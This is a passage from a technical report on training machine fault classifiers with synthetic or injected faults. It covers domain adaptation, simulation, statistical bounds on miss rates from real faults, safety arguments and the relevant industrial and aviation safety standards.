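| 120 | 78.3% | 83.3% |
| 60 | 75.0% | 83.3% |
| 12 | 71.1% | 82.3% |

Training only on synthetic faults gave a score of 59.6 percent, so standard adaptation helped even in its worst case. But adaptation lost half of its benefit when one fault became rare.

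The class-aware method gives the discriminator every feature multiplied by the classifier's probability for each condition, so 256 features and four conditions produce 1,024 inputs. The discriminator can then compare synthetic inner-ring faults with the real recordings that the classifier classifies as inner-ring faults, instead of with all real recordings. This step alone reached only 73.9 percent with 12 rolling-element recordings. Most of the gain came from a second step, which blends the features and predicted labels of random pairs of real recordings so that traces of a rare fault appear in more examples.

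The method depends on the classifier's first guesses about the real recordings being mostly right. If the classifier mistakes healthy running on hot days for a leak, training will align synthetic leaks with hot days and strengthen the mistake. The network also appears to have adapted to the same recordings later used to test it, though without their labels, so the scores are weak evidence of how well it would work on an unfamiliar bearing.

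In the hardest version of the experiment, all three faults were rare, with 120, 60 and 12 recordings against 1,200 healthy ones. Standard adaptation scored 72.6 percent and the class-aware method scored 82.3 percent. Even in this collection, 14 percent of the recordings were faulty, a much larger share than an ordinary machine would produce.

### Bearings from working wind turbines

The second experiment by Wang and colleagues used faults that had developed in service, which few tests of synthetic training do. The data came from a service that monitors wind turbine generators and records each turbine twice a day for 1.28 seconds. Experts had labelled the recordings using long-term trends, bearing replacement records and customer feedback, none of which the network received.

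The network had to distinguish healthy bearings, outer-ring defects and inner-ring defects, so guessing would score 33 percent. It scored 60.9 percent after training on synthetic faults alone, 64.5 percent with standard adaptation and 70.8 percent with the class-aware method. Adaptation gained up to 10 points here, compared with 23 in the hardest laboratory test, and the network still misclassified about three in ten examples.

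The collection held about twice as many faulty recordings (3,182) as healthy ones (1,643), whereas a fleet in normal operation produces more healthy recordings than faulty ones.

In both experiments, the data used for adaptation already included recordings of real faults, though these did not need labels for training. The archive of a large fleet may well contain some undiagnosed faults, but the operator of a single new compressor has no recorded faults, so adaptation can only match synthetic faults with data from healthy operation.

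### Borrowing a fault from other conditions

*Domain knowledge-informed Synthetic fault sample generation with Health Data Map* (Ha and Fink, 2023) addresses the case where every recording from the target conditions is healthy. Ha and Fink worked with a planetary gearbox, in which small "planet" gears circle inside a toothed ring. They arranged its vibration signal in a grid with one row for each tooth of a planet gear and one column for each tooth of the ring. A damaged planet tooth disturbs the vibration each time it meets the ring, so it appears as a horizontal streak.

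The first method cuts a long, thin patch from a healthy grid, strengthens it by a random factor and pastes it elsewhere in the grid. The second method extracts a streak from a real faulty grid. A network that has learned the healthy pattern under other conditions predicts what the faulty grid would look like without damage, and subtracting that prediction from the faulty grid leaves the streak. The program then scales the streak at random and adds it to healthy grids from the target conditions.

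Ha and Fink tested both methods on real damaged gears, using two types of sensor at steady and varying speeds. When a network was trained under one set of conditions and tested under another, its accuracy ranged from 54 to 97 percent, depending on the pair of conditions. Adding cut patches to the training data raised accuracy to 93 to 99 percent, and adding borrowed streaks raised it to 96 to 99 percent. When the cut patches kept their original strength, accuracy was only 58 to 72 percent, so choosing the severity mattered more than where the streak came from.

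Borrowing assumes that damage adds the same pattern at every speed and load. If the pattern changes with the load, the program pastes the wrong one. The test was also fairly easy, because the borrowed streaks and the test faults came from the same level of damage on the same rig, and the only fault was on a single tooth.

### Simulating a wide range of machines

Domain randomisation needs no real faults. The engineer varies the simulator's settings widely, hoping that the real machine falls within that range and that the classifier treats its data as one more variation. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes an early success in which a detector trained only on synthetic images, with random textures, lighting and camera positions, located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres.

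Karhinen, Hämäläinen and colleagues (2026), in *Data-driven torsional vibration-based fault diagnosis of large internal combustion engines*, trained a network on randomised simulations to diagnose faults in a 20-cylinder gas engine. They tested it on real measurements from a single flywheel sensor, where other systems need up to 40 sensors. It detected every fault and classified 95.7 percent of the measurements correctly. But they combined randomisation with feature alignment and with semi-supervised learning, which also learns from unlabelled data, so the result does not show how much randomisation contributed. The real measurements also included only one fault condition, so a network that could recognise no other fault might have scored just as well.

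Randomisation fails if it varies the wrong properties. *FactoryNet* (2026) contains 41,744 simulated runs of robot arms that pick up and place parts. The simulator varied the weight, size and friction of the parts, the positions and the speed, and injected six kinds of fault. Models trained on these simulations could recognise which stage of the task a real robot was in, scoring about two thirds as high as models trained on real data. They could not detect faults on either of the two real robots, and aligning the features did not help. Faults showed mainly in the motor current, which the simulator reproduced badly. The simulator also kept the masses of the arm's links and the strength of its motor control fixed, so it may not have varied the properties that mattered.

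*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* describes a similar problem with legged robots. Randomising the robots' dynamics was not enough until researchers improved the motor model. They then randomised only what remained uncertain.

Simulation ranges that are too wide can also hide faults. Suppose a simulation lets healthy pumps have any efficiency from 0.85 to 0.95, and a leak lowers a pump's efficiency by 0.05. A pump at 0.87 may be healthy, or it may be leaking and have started at 0.92. The classifier can tell these cases apart only if some other measurement differs. A record of the pump's efficiency when new would distinguish them better than more simulation.

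### What a few real faults add

In *Motor Fault Detection with a Hybrid Physics-based and Data-Driven Method*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated how far off-centre the rotor of a 0.75-kilowatt motor was, as a percentage of the 0.28-millimetre gap around it. They simulated 14 levels of offset from 5 to 70 percent, and took real recordings from a motor whose casing they could shift sideways by a known amount. For training, they used 100 short real recordings at two levels, 7.1 and 57.3 percent, and they tested on four levels in between.

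| Training data | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 7,350 simulated recordings | 23.3 |
| 100 real recordings | 12.2 |
| The simulated recordings, adapted to the 100 real ones | 5.5 |

An error of 5.5 points is about 0.015 millimetres. The paper's abstract presents the drop from over 12 percent to about 5 as the effect of adaptation on the same model, but the model with the 12 percent error was trained without simulated data. That model did about as well as always answering 32.2 percent, midway between the two training levels, which would give an error of 12.1 points on the same test. The fall from 23.3 to 5.5 points is better evidence for adaptation, although some of it may come from having real recordings, since none of the three experiments combined simulated and real data without adaptation.

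Ji and colleagues adapted the data by optimal transport, which moves the simulated examples onto the real ones with as little overall change to their features as possible. The method has to spread the simulated examples evenly over the real ones. That worked because half of the real recordings had a small offset and half a large one, much like the simulated set. If 99 of the 100 real recordings had come from a centred rotor, the same procedure would have moved almost every simulated fault onto healthy data.

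Other studies combine adaptation with training on a mixture of real and simulated faults. *Digital Twin-Driven Adaptive Sim-to-Real Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* used bearings run to failure and varied the share of real examples among the training faults. Accuracy rose from 81.7 percent with 10 percent real faults to 90.7 percent with 70 percent. With 10 percent real faults, more than a third of the recordings that the network classified as normal were faulty. In a study covered by *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management*, the advantage over training on real data alone grew as the real data became scarcer.

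Training on simulated faults can also make a network perform worse than leaving it untrained. In the bearing study, the experimenters froze the feature extractor and trained only a simple classifier on the Case Western data. An extractor with random weights gave 89.1 percent accuracy. One trained on simulated faults gave 86.1 percent, and aligning it with the real faults of the first dataset lowered this to 85.5 percent. The extractor did better than the random one only after further training that included real faults, when it reached 92.8 percent.

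### Few-shot learning

Few-shot learning goes further and tries to recognise each new fault from only one to ten labelled examples. In *Few-Shot Bearing Fault Diagnosis Based on Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2020) trained a network on many small classification tasks built from the Paderborn bearings with tool-made damage. They sought starting weights that would need only a small adjustment, based on a few examples, to handle a new task. They then gave the network a few labelled examples from a healthy bearing and four bearings damaged by running.

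It classified 90.6 percent of the other recordings correctly after one example of each, 96.3 percent after five and 97.2 percent after ten. Six competing methods scored between 91.6 and 97.5 percent with ten examples, so the examples mattered more than the choice of method. In a separate test with six kinds of damage, accuracy after five examples was lower, at 62.6 percent.

These scores look far better than the 75 percent that Lessmeier and colleagues obtained without any real damage in training. But each "fault" here is one physical bearing, and the few examples came from the same bearing as the test recordings. The network may have learned to recognise that bearing rather than the fault, a weakness that Vieira and colleagues found in much bearing research. The result supports a narrower use, recognising a fault when it returns on a machine where someone has already labelled it.

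### When the few real signals are healthy

When a paper claims good results from "a few real signals", those signals may come from healthy machines. In *Fault Diagnosis using eXplainable AI*, Brito, Susto and colleagues (2022) varied the number of real signals from 0 to 75, all recorded with the machine in its normal state. They added sine waves or impacts at the frequencies that each fault should produce, such as the rotation frequency for an unbalanced rotor, then trained a small network on seven conditions and tested it on real faults. The table shows the best result for each machine next to the result of training on real, labelled faults.

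| Machine | Injected faults | Real faults |
|---|---|---|
| Bearing that ran until it failed | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| Gearbox with damaged teeth | 92.5% | 98.9% |
| Rotor that was unbalanced, misaligned or loose | 95.5% | 99.8% |

Accuracy on all three machines was lowest without any real background signal. With one or two healthy signals, results varied widely between runs because any oddity in a signal reappeared in at least half of the training set. Brito and colleagues recommend 15 to 30 healthy signals, which are easy for an operator to record.

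The scores are high partly because the tests were simple. The machines ran at constant speed, and the bearing test contained only one kind of fault. Brito and colleagues also tried several numbers of healthy signals and reported the one that scored best on the real faults, a choice an operator without real faults could not make. Still, the rotor test was stricter than most, since they dismantled the rig and restored it to normal before introducing each fault.

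### Fitting the rule to recorded faults

A few recorded faults can also correct the injection rule. In Ha and Fink's gearbox study, the borrowed streaks take their shape from a recorded fault, and only their strength is random. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* describes SimOpt, which adjusts the range of simulator settings until simulated runs match recorded ones. In *FactoryNet*, calibrating the simulator to reproduce the motor current made one fault, an added payload, recognisable on the real robot.

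A fault's range of severities is harder to estimate than its shape. Suppose three recorded loose thermocouples read 2, 3 and 5 °C low. If the next one comes from the same distribution, it is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth among the four, so it has a 50 percent chance of falling outside the range from 2 to 5 °C. With nine recorded faults the chance is 20 percent, and with 19 it is 10 percent. An engineer with three examples should inject faults well outside their range, especially smaller ones, because small errors often go unrecorded.

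Fitting the injection rule too closely to recorded faults teaches the classifier to recognise those incidents and little else. A fault that was used to set the rule also cannot give a fair test of the classifier. With the four air leaks in the 2020 Porto record, an engineer could fit the rule to three leaks, test on the fourth, and repeat this for each leak in turn, which would give four fair tests, all on air leaks.

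### Withholding a diagnosis

None of these methods prepares a classifier for a fault that is missing from its list of known faults. Reporting such a fault as unknown would be safer than misnaming it. However, Dahiya and Gupta's diesel system could withhold a diagnosis and still labeled nearly every unfamiliar fault as a known one.

Withholding a diagnosis when its probability is low isn't enough, because classifiers can be most confident about examples unlike any they trained on. The measurement described earlier averages 0 on a healthy machine and 3 on one with a known fault, with a standard deviation of 1. After training on equal numbers of each, the best classifier gives a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e^(4.5 − 3x)) that a reading x comes from the known fault. This is 50 percent at 1.5, 99 percent at about 3 and practically 100 percent at 20. But 20 is 17 standard deviations above that fault's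 average, so the reading almost certainly comes from something else.

A better test measures how far an example lies from each known class and withholds the diagnosis if it is far from all of them. Zhang and colleagues cite a related method that weights test recordings by their similarity to the known conditions to identify unknown faults. The distance limit has to be set from data, because distances grow with the number of features. With 256 independent features, a typical member of a class lies about 16 standard deviations from its centre (the square root of 256), so a limit of 3 would reject practically every example. For each class, an engineer can set aside some examples and set the limit at the distance that 99 percent of them fall within.

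The fault examples are synthetic, though, and real cases of the same fault probably lie further out, so the classifier would withhold many diagnoses it could have made correctly. With a looser limit, it mislabels more unknown faults as known ones. Harmless changes can also push an example past the limit. Ha and Fink tested an anomaly detector, trained only on healthy data, on their gearbox, and it scored between 57 and 75 percent. On two of the four combinations of sensor and speed, it scored exactly 75.0 percent in every run, as it would if it misjudged one of four equal groups of recordings, perhaps the healthy ones made after the oil had warmed up.

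Domain adaptation makes it harder for the classifier to withhold a diagnosis, because it draws all the unlabelled real recordings towards the synthetic classes, including recordings of faults that nobody injected. If an engineer injected only air leaks and the unlabelled data included the Porto oil leak, adaptation could make the oil leak look like an air leak. Measuring a recording's distance from the synthetic classes on features from before the alignment avoids this. The alarm should stay on when the classifier withholds a diagnosis, so that a technician still inspects the machine.

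## What would justify using such a classifier where failure is dangerous?

The evidence needed to justify using a fault classifier depends on what happens when it is wrong. A missed oil leak on a Porto train can wreck the compressor and take the train out of service. A missed fault in a pump that cools a nuclear reactor could do far more damage.

If the classifier diagnoses a blocked pipe as a flow meter fault, the technician replaces a working meter and closes the job while the pipe is still blocked. The maintenance log then records a meter fault that never happened, and a developer who later trains the classifier on that log will teach it to repeat the mistake.

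False alarms cause harm more slowly, as technicians learn to ignore the classifier's alarms. Suppose a classifier raises an alarm for 95 percent of faults, but technicians check only half of its alarms because so many have been false. They then catch 47.5 percent of the faults, and would catch only 50 percent even if the classifier detected every fault.

Timing matters too. Netsch and colleagues judge a monitoring tool by its accuracy, how long before the failure it warns, and how clearly its output directs the repair. For safety purposes, an alarm that comes too late for anyone to act is a miss, but a test that counts every detection equally gives full credit to an alarm that comes ten seconds before a bearing seizes.

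### Advice, alarm or automatic shutdown

In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2026), proposes that the effort to assure an AI system should match both the safety risk and how much people rely on the system. A tool may need no formal qualification if people fully and independently check its output. If they act on the output unchecked in safety-related work, it does. For a fault classifier, the principle might work out like this:

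| Role | Effect of a miss | Effect of a false alarm | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to a technician who inspects on schedule anyway | The fault waits for the next inspection, as it would have without the classifier | An unnecessary look at a healthy part | The false alarm rate on healthy machines, and a few real faults of each kind |
| Alarm that replaces some inspections | Nobody looks until the machine fails | A wasted inspection and less trust in the next alarm | An upper bound on the miss rate from real faults |
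| Automatic shutdown | The machine runs on unless something else stops it | The machine stops when someone may need it | Upper bounds on misses and on false shutdowns in every operating mode, and separate protection |

An operator can move from the first row to the second without changing the software. For example, if technicians stop looking at a pump because the classifier has reported no faults for a year, the classifier has replaced the inspections, regardless of how the manual describes it. EASA warns that people may trust an AI system too much or too little, and that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

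Automatic shutdown is easiest to justify where stopping is safe. Stopping a conveyor belt loses some production, but stopping a cooling pump or an aircraft engine can be more dangerous than the fault.

### How many real faults are enough?

Suppose a classifier detects all n real faults in a test. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent, since any higher rate would make the result even less likely. This gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for all but small n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

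The last column of the table shows how long ten continuously running pumps would take to produce the faults if they failed at the same rate as the US nuclear pumps, which had one failure for every 40 years of running.

| Independent real faults, no misses | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | Time for ten pumps |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 16 years |
| 10 | 26% | 40 years |
| 30 | 9.5% | 120 years |
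| 300 | 1.0% | 1,200 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 12,000 years |

Catching all 30 faults therefore supports only the claim that the classifier misses fewer than about 10 percent of faults. One miss among the 30 raises that bound to about 15 percent. The developer would then need to test 46 faults in total, with no second miss, to bring the bound back below 10 percent.

IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, defines four levels for protection that has to act at most once a year. Protection at the lowest level must fail less than one time in 10 when needed, and at the next two levels less than one time in 100 and one in 1,000. A classifier that missed none of 30 test faults would only just meet the limit for the lowest level. That limit applies to the whole chain of sensor, wiring, classifier and shutdown valve, so the classifier alone would have to do better.

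The bound also applies only to the mix of faults in the test. If 25 of the 30 faults were air leaks and five were oil leaks, the bound for oil leaks alone would be 45 percent. A developer who wants to claim a miss rate below 10 percent for each of five kinds of fault needs 29 real examples of each, or 145 in total.

The false alarm rate is easier to bound because healthy data are plentiful. If the classifier raises no false alarms in 1,000 independent days of healthy running, its rate is below 0.3 percent a day, or about one false alarm a year, with the same confidence. The days should cover all seasons and loads, since results from a thousand mild days may not hold in a heatwave.

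### Why thousands of injected faults do not tighten the bound

Suppose the classifier also detects 10,000 injected faults without a miss. The same formula puts its miss rate below 0.03 percent, but only for faults that the injection rules produce. Real faults are a different population. If a share c of them resembles the injected ones, then

real miss rate = c × (miss rate on faults like the injected ones) + (1 − c) × (miss rate on the others)

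If 80 percent of real faults resemble the injected ones, and the classifier catches all of those but misses the rest, its miss rate on real faults is 20 percent. Even ten million injected faults of the same kinds would not lower that rate, because they only help the classifier detect faults that resemble them.

The engineer could try to show that c is high, but that also takes real faults. To be 95 percent confident that at least 90 percent of real faults resemble the injected ones, the engineer has to examine 29 real faults and find that all of them do. The advantage of checking the rules over testing the classifier directly is that the result carries over to later versions. The result holds only if the comparison includes every feature the classifier uses.

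In a few cases, engineering knowledge can replace a sample of real faults. If a data logger writes zero whenever a cable comes loose, an injected run of zeros is the same as the real fault, so a test on injected zeros is good evidence. The confidence comes from knowing the logger's design, not from the number of zeros injected.

Repeated recordings of one fault do not help much either. Treating the 525 ten-minute windows from the four Porto leaks as independent gives a bound of 0.6 percent, whereas four leaks give 53 percent. To allow for the likeness between windows of the same leak, statisticians estimate the effective number of independent examples as

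N ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × ρ]

where N is the number of windows, k is the average number per fault, and ρ measures how closely results within one fault agree, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ρ at 0.5, the 525 windows are worth about eight independent ones. With ρ at 1, they are worth four. Thirty leaks on one compressor have a similar limitation, since they show how the classifier performs on that compressor.

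Seeded faults are physically real, but the engineer chooses their type and size, so tests on thirty bearings with notches cut into them are evidence only about notches. Even records of natural faults are a selective sample, because they omit faults that nobody noticed, which are probably harder for a classifier to detect too.

### The argument a developer has to make

Safety engineers call a structured set of claims, each backed by evidence, a safety argument. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, builds one for a program that recognises traffic signs. It starts from what the car needs, such as detecting stop signs within 80 metres in 95 percent of camera frames. Hawkins turns this into a measurable requirement for the program, then into requirements for the data, and attaches evidence to each. For a compressor, the corresponding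 argument might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The list covers the failure modes that matter | The manufacturer's FMEA, compared with every repair record in the fleet | Repairs for faults that are not on the list |
| Each rule matches the physics of its fault | A written cause, formula and size range, compared with a real or seeded fault | A real leak that also changes the motor current, when the rule alters only the pressure |
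| The classifier recognises real faults | Results on real faults that nobody used for training, setting rules or choosing a version | Test and training recordings from the same leak |
| Unlisted faults lead to an inspection | Tests on real or seeded faults that the developer left out of training | An oil leak that the classifier reports as an air leak |
| Someone will notice if performance drops | A log of every fault and alarm, and a named person who reviews it | Misses that come to light only when a compressor fails |

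The first claim limits all the others. If the list covers 90 percent of past failures and the classifier detects 95 percent of those, it is sure to detect only 85.5 percent of all failures.

For the second claim, the developer can borrow a practice from healthcare. DNV's *Six steps to achieving trustworthy synthetic data in healthcare* includes a comparison with real-world benchmarks and ends with a "synthetic data card" that documents the results. A card for an injection rule would give the cause of the fault, the formula, the source of the size range, and the real fault the engineer compared it with. If the last field were blank, an assessor could see that the rule rests on opinion.

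For the third claim, the developer should set the real test faults aside before work begins. Hawkins has people outside the development team prepare the test data. Using the test faults sparingly is just as important. A classifier that misses 10 percent of faults has a 4 percent chance of detecting all 30 faults in a test set of that size. If the developer tries ten such versions, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one detects all 30 is 35 percent. Reporting only that version's result would wrongly suggest a miss rate below 10 percent.

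The fourth claim needs a test on faults outside the list, because a classifier that can withhold a diagnosis may not do so when it should, as the diesel study showed. The developer can remove one kind of fault from the training set, retrain, and check how often the classifier reports the missing kind as something else. The developer can repeat this for each kind without new recordings.

After installation, a silent trial, in which the classifier runs but nobody acts on its output, is useful for counting false alarms but unlikely to reveal many misses, because failures are rare. Ten pumps at the nuclear failure rate have a 61 percent chance of running for two years without any failure. Scheduled part replacements are a better way to find misses. If technicians open every bearing they remove and look for pits, they can find damage the classifier missed without waiting for a breakdown.

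Retraining produces a new classifier, and the old one's record does not automatically apply to it. The developer can run the new version on the stored test faults, but any that were used in training no longer count as a test.

### What the rules ask for

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, recommends fault injection to test whether a car's safety mechanisms react to a fault. According to *Representative Dataset Generation Framework for AI-based Failure Analysis*, the standard also recommends testing on hardware-in-the-loop rigs. The current edition, from 2018, has no provisions on data for training classifiers.

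ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends the standard to AI. It is a publicly available specification, which is less formal than a full standard, and it applies to AI that works as a safety mechanism. That would include a fault classifier that puts a car into a safe state. None of the specification's headings mentions synthetic data or fault injection, but Hawkins lists several requirements relevant to both. Safety analyses must identify "potential dataset insufficiencies, their root causes", and an injection rule that makes every slow fault look sudden would be an example. Each test case also needs pass and fail criteria. According to the software company Ansys, the specification includes representativeness and fidelity among its dataset properties, and generating synthetic test cases among its testing methods.

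Hawkins's example shows how extensively a developer can use synthetic data under the specification. The dataset had too few images with heavy rain, so a generative AI model produced more, and people checked a random sample. The final test also included altered images where real ones were unobtainable. This is easier to defend for photographs than for fault signals, because most people can judge whether a picture looks like rain, but hardly anyone can tell from a vibration recording whether the bearing has a pit.

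For industrial systems, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends inserting faults to check that safety equipment detects its own failures. It advises against using AI to correct faults at the upper three of its four safety levels and has no provisions on training data. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, covers AI in safety functions in any industry. It classifies systems by the task the AI performs and by how far existing standards can apply to the technology. The consultancy Critical Systems Labs suggests that other industries could use ISO/PAS 8800 in the interim.

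In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning in aviation, EASA writes that where data are incomplete or unrepresentative, "the existing data may be complemented with synthetic data", for instance from models, digital twins or virtual sensors. The passage covers the collection of training, validation and test data, and does not require the test data to be real. EASA does expect the test set to be independent of the other two, but would tolerate some overlap for low-criticality applications.

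The concept paper is guidance and has no legal force. In November 2025 EASA proposed formal specifications for trustworthy AI, and in June 2026 it released a third issue of the concept paper for a ten-week consultation. In September 2026 EASA still described both as proposals.

The EU's AI Act applies across industries. Article 10 requires data for high-risk systems to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors". It also requires developers to examine the data for "possible biases that are likely to affect the health and safety of persons", a provision that EASA has mapped to its own objectives. This requirement seems to cover an injection rule that produces only large faults, since that could bias a classifier towards missing small ones. The Act mentions synthetic data only in other contexts, such as avoiding the use of sensitive personal data.

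These duties do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending law came into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that the earlier date covers critical infrastructure. The Act's preamble lists water-pressure monitoring systems as an example of safety components in such infrastructure, so a classifier for a waterworks pump could come under the rules in 2027. Aircraft and cars have their own safety laws, which must take the Act's requirements into account.

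None of these provisions sets a minimum number of real faults, limits the share of synthetic data in a test, or describes how to show that an injected fault resembles a real one. ISO explains in the introduction to its specification that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk, so developers must make their own argument for each project. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) also describes the existing standards as high-level, and proposes turning desired dataset properties into measurable targets. In the defence sector, Thales (2026) found that checks on synthetic data are inconsistent and often lack statistical rigour, and that a check that works for one dataset may not work for another. Until regulators set numerical requirements, an operator buying a classifier can write its own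 into the contract, such as how many real faults of each kind the supplier must test the classifier on, and can also specify who chooses those faults.

### Safeguards that do not depend on the injected faults

An operator who cannot get 300 real faults can still make a system safe enough by relying less on the classifier.

A monitor trained only on healthy data doesn't depend on injection rules, which could be wrong. Netsch and colleagues describe projects that start with such a monitor and add diagnosis later, and the operator can keep both running. If the monitor raises an alarm while the classifier labels the machine healthy, a technician should inspect the machine, because a fault type that was never injected in training would look like this.

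The classifier and monitor together miss more faults than multiplying their miss rates suggests. Suppose the classifier misses 10 of 100 faults, and the monitor catches 80 percent of the faults that leave a trace in the sensor readings. If all ten missed faults leave a trace, the monitor should catch eight, and two remain. If five of the ten leave no trace, the monitor should catch only four of the other five, and six remain. The two programs' false alarms also add up.

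Redundant sensors can keep a controller working when one sensor fails. If two thermometers in the same place disagree, one is wrong, but the controller can't tell which. With three, it can use the middle reading without a rule for how thermometers fail. For example, if they show 80.1, 84.2 and 80.3 °C, it uses 80.3. If all three show about 84 °C, the machine is probably hot. A shared power supply can still corrupt all three readings at once, so each thermometer needs its own supply and wiring.

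Conventional limits, such as a pressure relief valve or a switch that cuts the power at a fixed temperature, act late but are simple to test. They should have sensors separate from the classifier's. In the earlier pump example, where the flow meter read 20 percent low, a limit based on the same meter would also have acted too late. The operator should wire the classifier so that it can stop the machine before the limit does, but can never block or delay the limit.

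### Pooling fault records

Sharing records between operators is the most direct way to get more real faults. The US nuclear plants recorded 249 failures of normally running pumps in 23 years. An operator with ten pumps would need about 1,000 years to see as many. If sensor recordings existed for all 249 and a classifier detected every one, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 1.2 percent.

Netsch and colleagues say that industrial organisations rarely share data with each other. In the car industry, public recordings of real faults are very rare because test data is confidential, according to *Representative Dataset Generation Framework for AI-based Failure Analysis*.

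Operators could avoid much of this difficulty by sharing results instead of recordings. Each operator would run the same version of the classifier on its own stored faults and report only the counts. The database that Netsch and colleagues propose already includes the information needed for each incident: whether the tool detected it beforehand, missed it or raised a false alarm. Ten operators with three faults each could then assemble a test set of 30 faults.

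For such a pool to be trustworthy, operators should list their confirmed faults from maintenance records before they run the classifier, or they may be tempted to leave out the misses. Each entry should give the machine model, the failure mode, the operating conditions and how a technician confirmed the fault. Without those details, nobody could tell whether the 30 faults came from machines like their own, or whether two operators had reported the same incident.
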